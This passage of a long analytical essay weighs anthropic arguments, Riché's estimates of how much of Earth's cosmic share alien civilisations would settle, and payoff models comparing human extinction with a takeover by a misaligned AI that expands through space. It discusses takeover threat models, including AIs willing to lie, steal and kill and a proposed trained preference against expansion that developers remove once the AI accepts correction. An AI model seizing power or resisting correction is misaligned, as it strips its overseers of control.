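| Third world | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 96.2% |
| Average before SIA | 17.2% | 17.2% | 65.7% | |
| Average after SIA | 1.4% | 1.4% | 97.1% | |

SIA lowers the chance of misaligned expansion from about 17% to 1.4%, but it lowers the chance of aligned expansion by just as much. Grace's argument is less reassuring than the title of her essay. An AI that killed everyone and then stopped would count as "no expansion", which SIA makes more likely.

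Direct evidence about AI could outweigh this effect in the example. SIA favours the third world over the second by 51 to 1, so evidence 51 times as likely in the second world as in the third would cancel this effect. But if only 1 civilisation in a billion expanded in the third world, the odds would be about 500 million to 1, and it is hard to see how experiments on Earth's AI systems could provide strong enough evidence to offset them.

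Under the self-sampling assumption, whether we should expect AI to take over space can depend on whether the reference class includes AIs. If it does, Grace says we should strongly expect no takeover, because a takeover could create so many AIs that it would be very unusual to find ourselves among the humans who came before it. If the class excludes AIs, the Doomsday argument implies that we should strongly expect a takeover.

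Anyone who rejects both rules in favour of ADT can avoid Grace's conclusion. The third world has 51 times as many civilisations at our stage as the second, but each is only 1/51 as likely to expand. Each expander gets the same amount of space in both worlds. For a total utilitarian, these factors cancel and the worlds keep equal weight, so misaligned expansion matters as much to their decisions as before. Xu and Shulman's objection about simulated civilisations also applies here, and they say they would prefer an approach close to ADT.

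### Alien AI as a threat to Earth

Even if humans align their own AI, they might encounter an extraterrestrial one. Naudé (2023), an economist at RWTH Aachen University, presents this as a neglected existential risk in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes as a thought experiment. He argues that if AI on Earth will eventually surpass humans and spread through the galaxy, the same has probably happened elsewhere, perhaps with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilisation we met would therefore probably be an AI.

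Naudé's first argument for treating it as hostile is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. Civilisations cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and a weaker one might suddenly overtake a stronger one. He describes a game in which Earth either broadcasts a signal or stays silent. If Earth broadcasts, a hidden civilisation can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a possible threat, while every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The hidden civilisation's best choice is therefore to strike, so Earth should stay silent.

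The result depends on those payoffs, which include no benefit from trade or cooperation and no penalty for attacking, although Naudé says a strike might reveal the attacker's location. Suppose Earth has a 1% chance of one day destroying the hidden civilisation, but a strike has a 2% chance of exposing the attacker to another civilisation that will destroy it. Attacking would then be a mistake even if cooperation had no benefit.

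A commenter on Lewis's argument proposed a similar game about whether to expand or hide. One of 100 civilisations is the strongest, but none knows which. If the strongest expands, it wins a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If it hides, everyone who hides gets a small prize and anyone who expands gets nothing. When all the others hide, a civilisation that expands has a 1 in 100 chance of the large prize, so expanding is better on average only if that prize is worth more than 100 times the small one. A whole galaxy's resources could easily be worth that much to an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, but a cautious AI might still hide.

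Naudé's second argument is that finite resources push civilisations to expand. Natural selection may favour those that do, and even a peaceful civilisation may settle its surroundings to keep a dangerous rival from taking them. An alien AI might therefore colonise Earth before humans could spread into space. This is hard to reconcile with the Dark Forest, where civilisations survive by staying hidden, because capturing starlight on a large scale produces waste heat that others could see.

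Naudé also concedes that both arguments may rely too much on human psychology. He cites Gale and colleagues, who suggest that superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another, and Lampton, who suggests that advanced AI might explore by remote sensing without travelling.

Garrett and Naudé give opposite advice in response to the same lack of detected alien civilisations. Garrett calls for strict international regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on several planets. Naudé thinks that speeding up AI may be a wise precaution, because humanity might need it to detect and resist an alien AI. He argues that humanity may eventually go extinct if it lacks advanced AI when an alien one arrives, but would have at least a small chance of survival with it.

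That is a reason to develop advanced AI eventually, but not to hurry. Suppose a century's pause would reduce the risk of a misaligned takeover on Earth from 10% to 9.9%, a reduction of 1 in 1,000. Even Cook's highest median estimate implies only about a 1 in 4 million chance that an expander would arrive during that century. The reduction in takeover risk would be about 4,000 times the added risk from aliens, even if advanced AI could guarantee a successful defence.

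Faster progress would also do little to close the technological gap. Naudé cites an estimate that we can expect to meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If technology keeps improving without limit, starting a century earlier would hardly matter against a rival with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. If technology eventually reaches a limit, as Olson assumes, humanity would have almost 500 million years to reach it even if it started a century later.

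## Riché's estimate: how much of Earth's share others would take

If humanity died out and left no successor, other civilisations might settle some of the galaxies its descendants would have held. In a series of online forum posts in 2025, Maxime Riché tried to estimate how many. He examined what he calls the saturation hypothesis, that most of the resources a civilisation from Earth would hold will go to other expanding civilisations if Earth's never expands. His measure is the recovery fraction, the share of those resources that others would take in Earth's absence. A misaligned AI that spread from Earth would count as Earth's expanding civilisation, so the measure only covers futures in which nothing from Earth expands.

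Riché's estimate is forum research and has not been peer reviewed. He extracted his figures from the published results of Finnveden and Cook, and ran no simulations of his own. He wrote the series to introduce a research project he was seeking funding for, and Cook gave him feedback on the series.

### A map with two spheres

Suppose Earth could reach 1,000 galaxies if it had no competitors. One other civilisation starts at the same time with the same reach, and its home is half as far away as Earth's settlers could eventually travel. Both civilisations can reach 633 of Earth's 1,000 galaxies, and only Earth can reach the other 367. The frontiers meet halfway, so Earth gets half of the shared galaxies and holds 684 in total. If Earth sent nobody, the neighbour would also take Earth's 317 shared galaxies, and the other 367 would stay empty. The recovery fraction is 317/684, or 46%.

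Riché's marginal saturation measure for Earth is the remaining 54%, the share of Earth's territory that would otherwise stay empty. Formally it is a derivative, the rate at which the settled share of that territory rises as expanders from Earth are added. He approximates it by comparing the territory with and without Earth's civilisation:

*M* = (*R* − *R*₀)/*R*

where *R* is what Earth would hold and *R*₀ is the part of it that others would take in Earth's absence. The recovery fraction is 1 − *M*.

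The result depends heavily on who arrives first, even if the spheres stay the same size:

| Who gets the shared galaxies | Earth holds | Others would take | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth gets all of them | 1,000 | 633 | 63% |
| Each gets the nearer half | 684 | 317 | 46% |
| The neighbour gets all of them | 367 | 0 | 0% |

In Finnveden's results, others would eventually settle about 98% of the space Earth could reach if Earth were absent, but they would take only 64% of the part that Earth would have held. The figures differ because a civilisation that starts very late gets only the galaxies nobody else can reach, which would stay empty without it. Riché points out that Earth formed rather late for a habitable planet, and that Finnveden assumed other civilisations typically take as long to appear as ours did. The recovery fraction would be about 98% if Earth had been by far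 the first to expand, and zero if it had been by far the last.

### Many competitors

With more civilisations, the map depends on their density, *D*. Riché defines this as the average number of expanding civilisations that would start in a volume the size of the affectable universe if none blocked another. He includes the blocked ones because some of them could start expanding if Earth left its territory empty.

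To illustrate, Riché assumes that all civilisations start at the same moment, at random places, and spread at the speed of light. If an average of *D* civilisations can reach any given point, the chance that none can is e^(−*D*).

| *D* | Space settled | Space at least two could reach | New space from one more civilisation, as a share of its reach | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.5% |
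| 0.33 | 28% | 4% | 72% | 16% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 5% | 84% |

Riché uses the fourth column as his marginal measure here, and notes that it falls about twentyfold between an empty universe and a density of 3. But that column divides the new space by everything the extra civilisation could reach, whereas the recovery fraction should divide by what it would actually hold. In this model a civilisation holds an average of (1 − e^(−*D*))/*D* of its reach, and the share of its territory that would otherwise stay empty is

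*D*/(e^*D* − 1)

The last column uses this formula. At a density of 1, Earth's absence would leave 58% of its territory empty, not 37%. Riché's main estimates do not rely on this simple model, and the 84% in the bottom row matches his figure for Cook's model only by coincidence.

### Weighting the possible worlds

Since nobody knows the density, Riché averages the marginal loss over all possible values:

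*L* = ∫ *P*(*D*) *W*(*D*) *M*(*D*) d*D* / ∫ *P*(*D*) *W*(*D*) d*D*

*P*(*D*) is the probability of each density, *M*(*D*) is the marginal loss at that density, and *W*(*D*) is how much our decisions matter there. The overall recovery fraction is 1 − *L*.

Under pure causal decision theory, *W* includes only what one civilisation from Earth would hold. This amount is largest when Earth is alone, and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the density of expanders once there is more than one per affectable universe.

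Under a theory that counts exact copies, we also multiply by the number of civilisations that share our evidence and make the same choice. At low densities, more expanders mean more copies, so *W* rises. Above a density of about 1, the expanders start to crowd one another and fewer civilisations see an empty sky like ours, so the copies' total territory falls.

Suppose the density is equally likely to be 0.01 or 2. In the simple model, Earth would hold 99.5% of its reach in the first world and 43% in the second. Under causal decision theory, the first world therefore gets 70% of the weight, and the average recovery fraction is 21%. If we also count the copies of us, which are 200 times as numerous in the second world, that world gets 99% of the weight, and this change in weighting alone raises the average to 68%.

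Riché presents this as a choice between decision theories, but it also depends on the anthropic rule. A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA already considers the second world 200 times as probable, so also arrives at 68%. Finnveden calculated the 64% using SIA. Riché's causal case therefore describes someone who neither accepts SIA nor counts the choices of copies.

Riché suggests that people who are unsure which decision theory is right may still follow the one that counts copies. If someone gives that theory only a 1% chance of being right, and there are a million copies, its stakes weighted by that chance are about 10,000 times as large as those of the causal theory. He admits that this argument is not fully rigorous. It requires a common scale for comparing what matters under the two theories, and the same reasoning would let a very implausible theory dominate a decision if the stakes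 under it were large enough.

There may also be no exact copies. Riché expects them if the universe is infinite, or if it is finite but very large and its starting conditions could take only a limited number of values. He thinks there would be none in a finite universe whose starting conditions can vary continuously.

### The estimates

The 64% comes directly from Finnveden's base case. For Cook's model, Riché used a graph of the share of Earth's territory that no one else would take, weighted for a total utilitarian who uses ADT and assumes that no expander is visible. He first estimated the average by eye at about 18%. He then counted pixels and got 16%, which gives a recovery fraction of 84%.

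| What the weights count | Recovery fraction, Finnveden | Recovery fraction, Cook | Weight on low-density worlds, Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | up to 1% | up to 50% | 50% |
| Exact copies and the resources they would hold | 64% | 84% | 6% |
| Exact copies only | probably slightly over 64% | 90% | 0.1% |

Low-density worlds here are those with fewer than three expanders per affectable universe. Most of the difference between the rows comes from the last column. Counting copies moves nearly all the weight to worlds where Earth has several competitors.

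Riché concludes that the saturation hypothesis is mostly incorrect under pure causal decision theory. The limits of 1% and 50% are approximate, because they assume that in every low-density world Earth's whole territory would otherwise stay empty. In the simple model, others would already recover 69% of it at a density of 2. The error should be small because both models spread the probability over many factors of ten. The 1% mostly reflects Finnveden's deliberately pessimistic prior on the origin of life, so the choice of prior matters a great deal for someone who does not count copies.

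Riché describes the hypothesis as "84% representative of reality". This figure is a weighted average, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. It could come from a mixture of worlds with almost complete recovery and worlds with none.

The difference between 64% and 84% also deserves little weight, because both lie within the 30% to 95% range that Finnveden thought plausible when discussing *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*.

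### Another intelligent species on Earth

Riché says "84% or more" partly because a civilisation descended from other animals might colonise space after human extinction, as *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* had already suggested. Riché notes that Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and that evolution may tend towards greater intelligence. If a later species expanded, the loss from our extinction would come only from the delay.

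By Ord's figures, a delay of 100 million years would put only 2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If there were a 50% chance that another species would start expanding in 100 million years, the expected recovery fraction would be 49% even in an otherwise empty universe. This adjustment therefore matters under causal decision theory too. A 20% chance of a prompt successor would raise an estimate of 84% to about 87%.

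The chance itself is very uncertain. In a separate online discussion, one participant noted that the human and chimpanzee lineages split about 5.5 million years ago. If a chimpanzee-like species takes that long on average to produce something like humans, the chance of failing to do so within a billion years is

e^(−1,000/5.5) ≈ 10⁻⁷⁹

The participant warned that the real chance of failure would be higher, because the waiting time might follow a different distribution and some disasters would also kill our close relatives. A larger problem is that the average comes from a single lineage, ours, which succeeded, and we could not have observed a history in which it failed.

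Recovery could be very unlikely under the hard-steps model. If intelligence is a typical hard step that life would have to repeat, the chance of repeating it within a billion years is about 1% in the first of Cook's two example worlds and 4% in the second. The odds could be much better if Mills and colleagues are right that intelligence becomes likely once the environment is suitable, provided that whatever killed humans left the environment intact.

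### Resources that run down

Other civilisations might reach Earth's territory long after settlers from Earth would have, and some of the resources could be gone by then. Based on Cook's results, Riché guesses that the delay could range from zero, at the border between two territories, to 40 billion years or more.

The loss depends on which resources a civilisation can use. Riché counts dark energy and dark matter as 96% of the universe's energy, hydrogen and helium gas as 3.7%, and stars as 0.5%. He gives a 50% chance that the main resource is dark energy, dark matter or gas, in which case the delay causes little loss, and a 20% chance that Earth soon produces a new expander. In the remaining 30% of cases, late arrivals lose about 20% of the value. The overall loss is 6%, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

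Riché calls these guesses speculative, and the 20% looks too low for a civilisation that relies on starlight. It assumes that the average delay is 20 billion years and that orange dwarfs burn for about 100 billion. In Cook's model they last 15 to 30 billion, so many would burn out before anyone else arrived. Even if late arrivals found nothing useful in that 30% of cases, the estimate would fall only to 59%.

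The loss may also be smaller, because a civilisation that extracted energy by dropping matter into black holes, as Ord describes, would lose very little by arriving late. By contrast, nobody knows how to use dark energy as a power source, so its share of the universe's total energy is a poor guide to what settlers could use.

### A wider set of agents

Exact copies are the narrowest group whose choices might go along with ours. Riché also considers two wider groups.

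The first consists of approximate copies, which are like us except that they may appear at any date. The second consists of what he calls shapers, the people or other agents who largely determine how their civilisation expands. On Earth these might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more widely spread.

Neither group has to see an empty sky, so the total space their civilisations hold rises with density until space is full and then stays level. This gives crowded worlds more weight, and Riché expects the recovery fraction to exceed 84%, though he did not calculate by how much. He argues that these agents are so numerous that even a weak correlation with them would matter more than a perfect one with our exact copies.

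But if other civilisations' choices are correlated with ours, some of the civilisations expected to take Earth's territory might fail to expand for the same reason that Earth did. In the simple model with a density of 2, others would recover 69% of the territory if one civilisation dropped out. If half of all civilisations dropped out, the rest would recover only 46% of what that half would have held. Correlation between exact copies largely doesn't cause this problem, because copies are usually too far apart to compete for the same galaxies. Small changes in risk also make little difference. If 1% of civilisations dropped out, the others would still recover 68%. The 84% estimate is therefore easier to defend for small changes in the chance of expansion than for a common cause that stops many civilisations.

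### Objections from readers

One commenter, an astrobiologist, thought the density of alien civilisations was far too speculative to guide decisions about where to donate potentially millions of dollars. The commenter argued that the origin of life, the development of sentience and the spread of civilisations all involve too many unknowns, and that putting numbers on them does not help us understand them better. The commenter preferred to consider only our own civilisation and its descendants, and perhaps only the next few thousand years in the Solar System.

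Riché replied that greater uncertainty strengthens his hypothesis, as long as copies count. Another reader argued that distrusting a best guess about aliens does not justify treating their effect as zero. On this view, if we cannot sensibly estimate what others would do with the space, we may be unable to tell whether reducing extinction risk does more good than harm. The recovery fraction alone cannot settle this, because it measures how much space others would take, not whether they would use it as well as we would.

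## Extinction compared with misaligned AI when others could settle the same space

A model that compares extinction with a takeover by misaligned AI needs the recovery fraction and a value for what each possible occupant would do with the space. The payoff model below is illustrative and uses round numbers for every input except the recovery fraction. Its letters have new meanings.

The territory that an expanding civilisation from Earth would hold is worth 1 if the expansion is aligned and *m* if a misaligned AI carries it out. If nothing expands from Earth, other civilisations take a fraction *f* of it (the recovery fraction) and create a value of *e* per unit of resources. The rest stays empty and counts as zero, so extinction is worth *fe*.

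Let *p* be the chance that an expansion from Earth is aligned. On average, avoiding extinction then gains

*p* + (1 − *p*)*m* − *fe*

Making certain that the expansion is aligned instead of misaligned gains

1 − *m*

The table assumes that a misaligned AI creates nothing of value (*m* = 0) and that alignment has even odds (*p* = 0.5).

| Recovery fraction (*f*) | Value others create (*e*) | Gain from avoiding extinction | Gain from alignment |
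|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 1 | −0.34 | 1 |

The gain from alignment stays the same because something from Earth holds the territory whether or not AI is aligned. The gain from avoiding extinction shrinks as others recover more. It is negative in the last row, which assumes that others always use the space well while Earth has only an even chance of doing so.

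These figures cover only the long-run use of space, so they leave out everyone alive today, who would die whatever happened to distant galaxies. They also assume that a surviving civilisation will certainly expand. If it has only a 50% chance of expanding, and others take the same territory if it doesn't, avoiding extinction gains half as much.

### If others face the same odds

The negative result depends on others doing better than Earth. If they have the same odds of alignment and create the same value in each case, then *e* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*, and avoiding extinction gains

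(1 − *f*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*]

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the gain from avoiding extinction is never negative as long as the average expansion has positive value. With *f* at 0.84, the gain is 0.08, which is 16% of the 0.50 it would be if Earth were alone. If the average expansion did more harm than good, avoiding extinction would have a negative effect on this measure, but that effect would also be only 16% as large as if Earth were alone.

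Even if each civilisation is equally likely to produce aligned or misaligned expanders, the two kinds may not split the space equally. In the earlier example, misaligned expanders were twice as fast as equally common aligned ones and took about eight ninths of the space. That would lower *e* from 0.5 to 0.11 and raise the gain from avoiding extinction to 0.41. A fast misaligned AI from Earth would also take more space from its neighbours, but the model leaves out this loss.

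Multiplying an average *f* by an average *e* can also mislead. Suppose that in one world others take all the territory and create 0.2 units of value per unit of territory, while in an equally likely world they take 20% of it and create 0.8. The average *f* is 0.6 and the average *e* is 0.5, which multiply to 0.30, but the average of *fe* is 0.18. If others tend to create less value per unit in worlds where they take more territory, the product of the averages overstates how much value they would recover.

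### A takeover that shuts others out

With *f* at 0.84 and *e* at 0.5, extinction is worth 0.42 and a takeover by a valueless AI is worth 0. Takeover is worse because the AI occupies space that other civilisations would have used. Takeover is worse than extinction whenever *m* is less than *fe*.

A commenter on the forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* estimated that preventing such an AI would be about three times as good as preventing extinction. The estimate uses the rounded 70% and 30% from Finnveden's results. Compared with a good human future, extinction wastes the 30% that would stay empty, while the AI wastes everything. The general ratio is

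(1 − *m*) / (1 − *fe*)

| *f* | *e* | *m* | Loss from takeover, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 times |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0 | 6.3 times |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 times |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.70 | 1 | −0.5 | 5 times |

This ratio assumes that preventing either disaster guarantees aligned expansion. But preventing a pandemic leads only to the average future, so the first table shows a gain of 0.08 from avoiding extinction and 1 from alignment, a ratio of more than 12. The commenter's estimate also assumes that whoever reaches space first can keep it.

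Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that every AI catastrophe would block other civilisations. For example, humans might gradually lose control to many systems, with no single agent pursuing expansion. If only half of AI catastrophes led to expansion, an average one would be worth 0.21 in the example where extinction is worth 0.42. It would still be worse than extinction, but by half as much as if every catastrophe led to expansion.

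Extinction could also be worse than misaligned AI. If other civilisations would fill the space with suffering, so that *e* was −0.5, extinction would be worth −0.42, while an AI that covered the same galaxies with lifeless machinery would be less bad.

### The similarity hypothesis

The value of *e* is much harder to estimate than the amount of space others would take. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) proposes the similarity hypothesis, that other expanding civilisations would create about as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth. Together with the saturation hypothesis, it implies that the total value of the future would barely depend on whether Earth produced an expanding civilisation.

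Riché guesses that other civilisations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit as Earth's, but uses 90% to be cautious. With a recovery fraction of 84%, they would replace about 75% of the value lost. He compares these other civilisations with Earth's average future, which already includes the chance of misalignment. In the payoff model, Earth's average is 0.5, so 90% of it gives *e* = 0.45 and a gain from avoiding extinction of 0.12.

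He is very uncertain about these figures. His 80% interval for the ratio runs from a quarter to twice Earth's value, which gives a gain from about 0.4 down to −0.34. The gain reaches zero if others do 19% better than Earth.

Much of the case for similarity rests on ignorance. According to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first in Riché's series, people may know too little about how human ancestry would affect a far-future civilisation to expect it to be better or worse than others. Riché therefore treats Earth as typical until strong evidence shows otherwise.

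But equal ignorance justifies equal expectations only if the standard of value has no special connection with humans. Suppose there are ten equally common families of values, and a civilisation that fulfils values from a family other than ours creates only 0.1 by our standards. The average aligned civilisation elsewhere is then worth 0.19. If half of the others are aligned and the rest create nothing, *e* is 0.095 and avoiding extinction gains 0.42. This restores most of the gain from avoiding extinction, even though we know nothing about any particular alien species.

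The same post quotes a similar argument from Brauner and Grosse-Holz. They expect that what people would want after careful reflection depends partly on human culture and the human brain, and so overlaps more with the preferences of a civilisation descended from humans than with those of other civilisations. The overlap would be smaller if Earth's descendants changed enough over billions of years to lose those preferences.

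Riché's other main argument is that few kinds of civilisation are likely to lead an expansion. The founders of such a civilisation must have come through a series of contests between forms of life, species, countries, companies and finally the people who shape the first superintelligences. Each contest might narrow the range of possible values. Repeated dealings with the same neighbours, or a reputation to protect, might also favour cooperation on any planet.

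These pressures are better evidence about abilities and social habits than about ultimate aims. A species could keep agreements reliably and still not care about the suffering of anyone outside them. Riché uses the contests to argue for similarity and does not review the arguments against it.

There is just as little evidence about compassion. Brian Tomasik, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, suspects that humans are unusually compassionate and that a random replacement would probably be less so. Bonobos might do better than humans, but chimpanzees or killer whales might do much worse. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space would need to be cooperative and might therefore be more moral. Tomasik replied that such a species could also keep the peace through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty to its own group. Anthony DiGiovanni,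 also quoted there, weighs the widening of human moral concern against factory farming and genocide, and notes that all the evidence comes from one species.

### Soares's ranking

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, ranked the possible futures very differently in a 2022 essay. From best to worst, his order is:

1. Humans with an aligned superintelligence
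2. Humans who somehow never build one
3. A random alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence
4. A misaligned AI built by humans

He guesses that the value falls by a large factor at each step, and by orders of magnitude at the first two. He stresses that these are rough personal judgements.

Soares rates aliens above misaligned AI because aliens, like humans, would have evolved. Any species that evolved under pressure to leave descendants may have some aims that humans recognise, such as caring for its young. AI developers instead select systems for performance on chosen tasks, which he thinks is much less likely to produce anything we would value. He expects a misaligned AI to fill its territory with something like tiny, repetitive molecular structures. He still ranks aliens well below humans because he thinks good futures depend on many details that another species would be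 unlikely to share.

A likely difference in consciousness adds to the gap. Soares puts the odds at two or three to one against most advanced alien species being conscious. For misaligned AI, he is about 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. But he thinks a civilisation without consciousness could still have value, because its history and culture might interest us.

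If each step down his ranking cut value by a factor of ten, aligned expansion from Earth would be worth 1, aligned aliens 0.01 and misaligned AI 0.001. Even if every other expander were aligned, extinction would be worth only 0.0084. With even odds of alignment on Earth, avoiding extinction would add 0.49 in expected value, almost as much as if nobody else existed. Extinction would still be better than takeover, but both would lose over 99% of the possible value. The threefold difference between extinction and takeover therefore holds only if others do nearly as well as humans.

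Someone who gave equal credence to Riché's 0.45 and this example's 0.01, and accepted a common scale for comparing them, would use *e* = 0.23, and avoiding extinction would then gain 0.31. This average comes mostly from the optimistic estimate of alien value.

Soares also argues that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light years away, human extinction would waste all the stellar fuel within that distance. But alien settlers moving at half the speed of light could cross that distance in about a billion years, if we ignore the expansion of space, and most stars would still have plenty of fuel.

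### Selection for values that spread

The civilisations that would take Earth's territory are those that survived, wanted to expand and did so quickly, so they are not a random sample. One reader of Riché's series suggested that natural selection favours values that help genes spread, that some reckless civilisations destroy themselves, and that a desire for space gives others an advantage.

For example, suppose half of civilisations are careful and half are eager. Careful ones would create a value of 1 per unit of resources but have a 10% chance of expanding. Eager ones would create 0.2 and have a 90% chance. The average civilisation would create 0.6, but the average expander would create only 0.28, because nine out of ten expanders are eager.

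The same selection applies to Earth. If we don't know which kind we are, we should expect our own expansion to create 0.28 per unit too, the same as anyone else's. If we knew that we were careful, expanding would create 1 − 0.84 × 0.28 = 0.76 more per unit than leaving the space to others. But we would have a 10% chance of expanding, so surviving would gain only 0.08 on average. Selection for expansion therefore makes alien futures look worse without necessarily making human survival more valuable.

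Misaligned AI complicates this argument, because a gentle species could lose control of its AI, which could then expand ruthlessly. The average value others create therefore also depends on how often they solve alignment. If aligned aliens were as good as aligned humans and misaligned AI created nothing of value, avoiding extinction would be worth −0.17 if 80% of other expanders were aligned and 0.33 if 20% were.

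Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and that many advanced species are smarter or better coordinated than humans. A species with a hive mind, for example, would have less reason to race to build AI. He therefore expects aliens to align their AI more often than humans would, but he expects those that succeed to create much less value by human standards.

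### Steering only our own future

Another reader found the similarity hypothesis implausible because people can influence the human future but not an alien one. Riché replied that the hypothesis compares the average value of the two futures, not how much anyone can change them.

Survival is more valuable if survivors can improve the odds of alignment. If they could raise those odds from 50% to 90%, avoiding extinction would gain 0.48 instead of 0.08 in the middle case of the first table. But a good estimate of *p* should already include the improvements survivors are likely to make, and *e* should include similar efforts elsewhere. Influence over our own future is a stronger reason to work on alignment than to prevent extinction. Raising *p* by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × (1 − *m*) to the value of an expansion, whatever others would do with the space.

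*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes an exchange in which the philosopher William MacAskill said someone could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving on Earth after humans, and a 90% chance on aliens settling the same star systems. If the two were independent, the space would have only a 1% chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly change how someone used the resources there, rather than whether anyone did.

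Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. Someone who gives that a 50% chance, and doesn't give crowded worlds extra weight for containing more copies of us, would halve the 0.42 that others recover in the middle case to 0.21. Avoiding extinction would then gain 0.29.

### Could a misaligned AI create value or suffering?

So far *m* has mostly been zero. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that a misaligned superintelligence might create something of value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have raised the possibility that it would do harm.

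Finnveden thinks an AI that takes over is less likely to have kept any of the kindness its developers tried to train into it. They would also have trained it not to disempower humans, so a takeover would show that they had little control over its values. Takeovers are also more likely to succeed if the AI is willing to lie, steal and kill.

In the next table, *p* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.84. In the second column, *e* stays at 0.5. In the third, others are assumed to face the same odds as Earth, so their average also changes with *m*.

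| Value of misaligned expansion (*m*) | Avoiding extinction, *e* = 0.5 | Avoiding extinction, same odds for others | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.92 | −0.08 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Aligning AI adds the most value when misaligned AI would cause suffering, and the least when its future would be nearly as good as ours. With *e* at 0.5, avoiding extinction adds more value than alignment once *m* exceeds about 0.61. If misaligned AI is also valuable elsewhere, as in the third column, this threshold rises to about 0.85.

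Some people also doubt that aligned expansion would be good. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that future humans might have terrible lives, or that humane values might have little control over the future. Tomasik (2011) thinks in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide it. If so, aligned expansion would have a negative value too for someone who counts only suffering, though happiness could still outweigh the suffering.

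For such a person, aligned expansion might be worth −1, misaligned expansion −3 and expansion by others −2 per unit. With the same *p* and *f*, avoiding extinction would reduce expected value by 0.32, while alignment would increase it by 2. Tomasik likewise encourages people to make any intergalactic future more humane instead of trying to ensure that one happens.

### What to prioritise

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point may be easier or harder than reducing alignment risk by the same amount. If the gain from alignment is 1 and the gain from avoiding extinction is 0.08, as in the middle case, work on extinction would do as much good as work on alignment if the same effort removed 12.5 times as many percentage points of risk.

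Riché tried to account for difficulty by assuming that equal effort changes the logarithm of the odds by an equal amount. Effort that raises a probability from 50% to about 52% would then raise a probability of 1% to only about 1.1%. In his optimistic scenario, humans have a 50% chance of solving alignment, in which case their civilisation always expands. If they fail, the AI has a 50% chance of expanding, and otherwise nothing from Earth does. He counts misaligned expansion as worth nothing.

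| Use of effort | Riché, others replace no value | Riché, others replace 75% | Recalculated, others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Stop misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Make expansion aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Riché's figures for the last two rows seem too high because they leave out how often each measure would matter. Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding helps only in the half of cases where alignment fails, and making expansion aligned helps only in the three quarters of cases where something expands. In the last column, which includes these factors, alignment still ranks first, and the value of preventing extinction still falls by three quarters when others would replace most of the lost value.

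Human survival is also a poor measure of success against AI. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves humans as we preserve giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, and the payoff model also gives it a value near zero. The paper suggests that less drastic but lasting improvements to the future might be worth more than reducing existential risk. In the middle case of the payoff model, removing a 10% risk of extinction gains 0.008, while leaving that risk in place and making aligned futures 10% better gains 0.045.

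Some AI safety measures might look harmful on this accounting. An early AI might be able to kill everyone but not to survive and spread afterwards. Stopping it would save humanity but leave open the possibility that a stronger AI takes over later. If the chance of alignment later were 50%, stopping the early AI would gain 0.08. If it were only 20%, stopping the early AI would lose 0.22. Riché thinks such a reversal unlikely, and the calculation again leaves out everyone who would die.

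The gain from stopping misaligned AI's expansion is *fe* − *m*, which is 0.42 in the middle case and zero if Earth is alone. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space, which developers could remove once they had an AI that reliably accepted correction. For this to work, the training that instilled the preference would have to succeed even though the rest of the AI's training had failed.

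A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* gave a reason to leave space for others even if their values differ from ours. Under evidential decision theory, if we choose to avoid disasters that take resources from other civilisations, that is evidence that civilisations elsewhere choose the same, and some of them may leave space for agents who share our values. The argument works only if their decisions are correlated with ours, and its strength depends on how many civilisations reason this way and how much space their restraint would save.

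## Which assumptions move the conclusions

The models lead to conflicting conclusions about whether anyone else will settle the space Earth could reach, and about how much is lost if Earth settles none of it. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

The figures for the anthropic rule, hard steps, long-lived stars and visibility come from Cook's Center on Long-Term Risk report. The recovery fractions come from Riché's reading of the same report, and the speed figures come from Olson's formula under SIA. The last four rows use the payoff model. They start from a 50% chance that an expansion from Earth is aligned, a recovery fraction of 84%, a value of 0.5 for what others create in each unit of space, and a value of zero for misaligned expansion.

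| Assumption changed | Conclusion affected | Size of the change | Does it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
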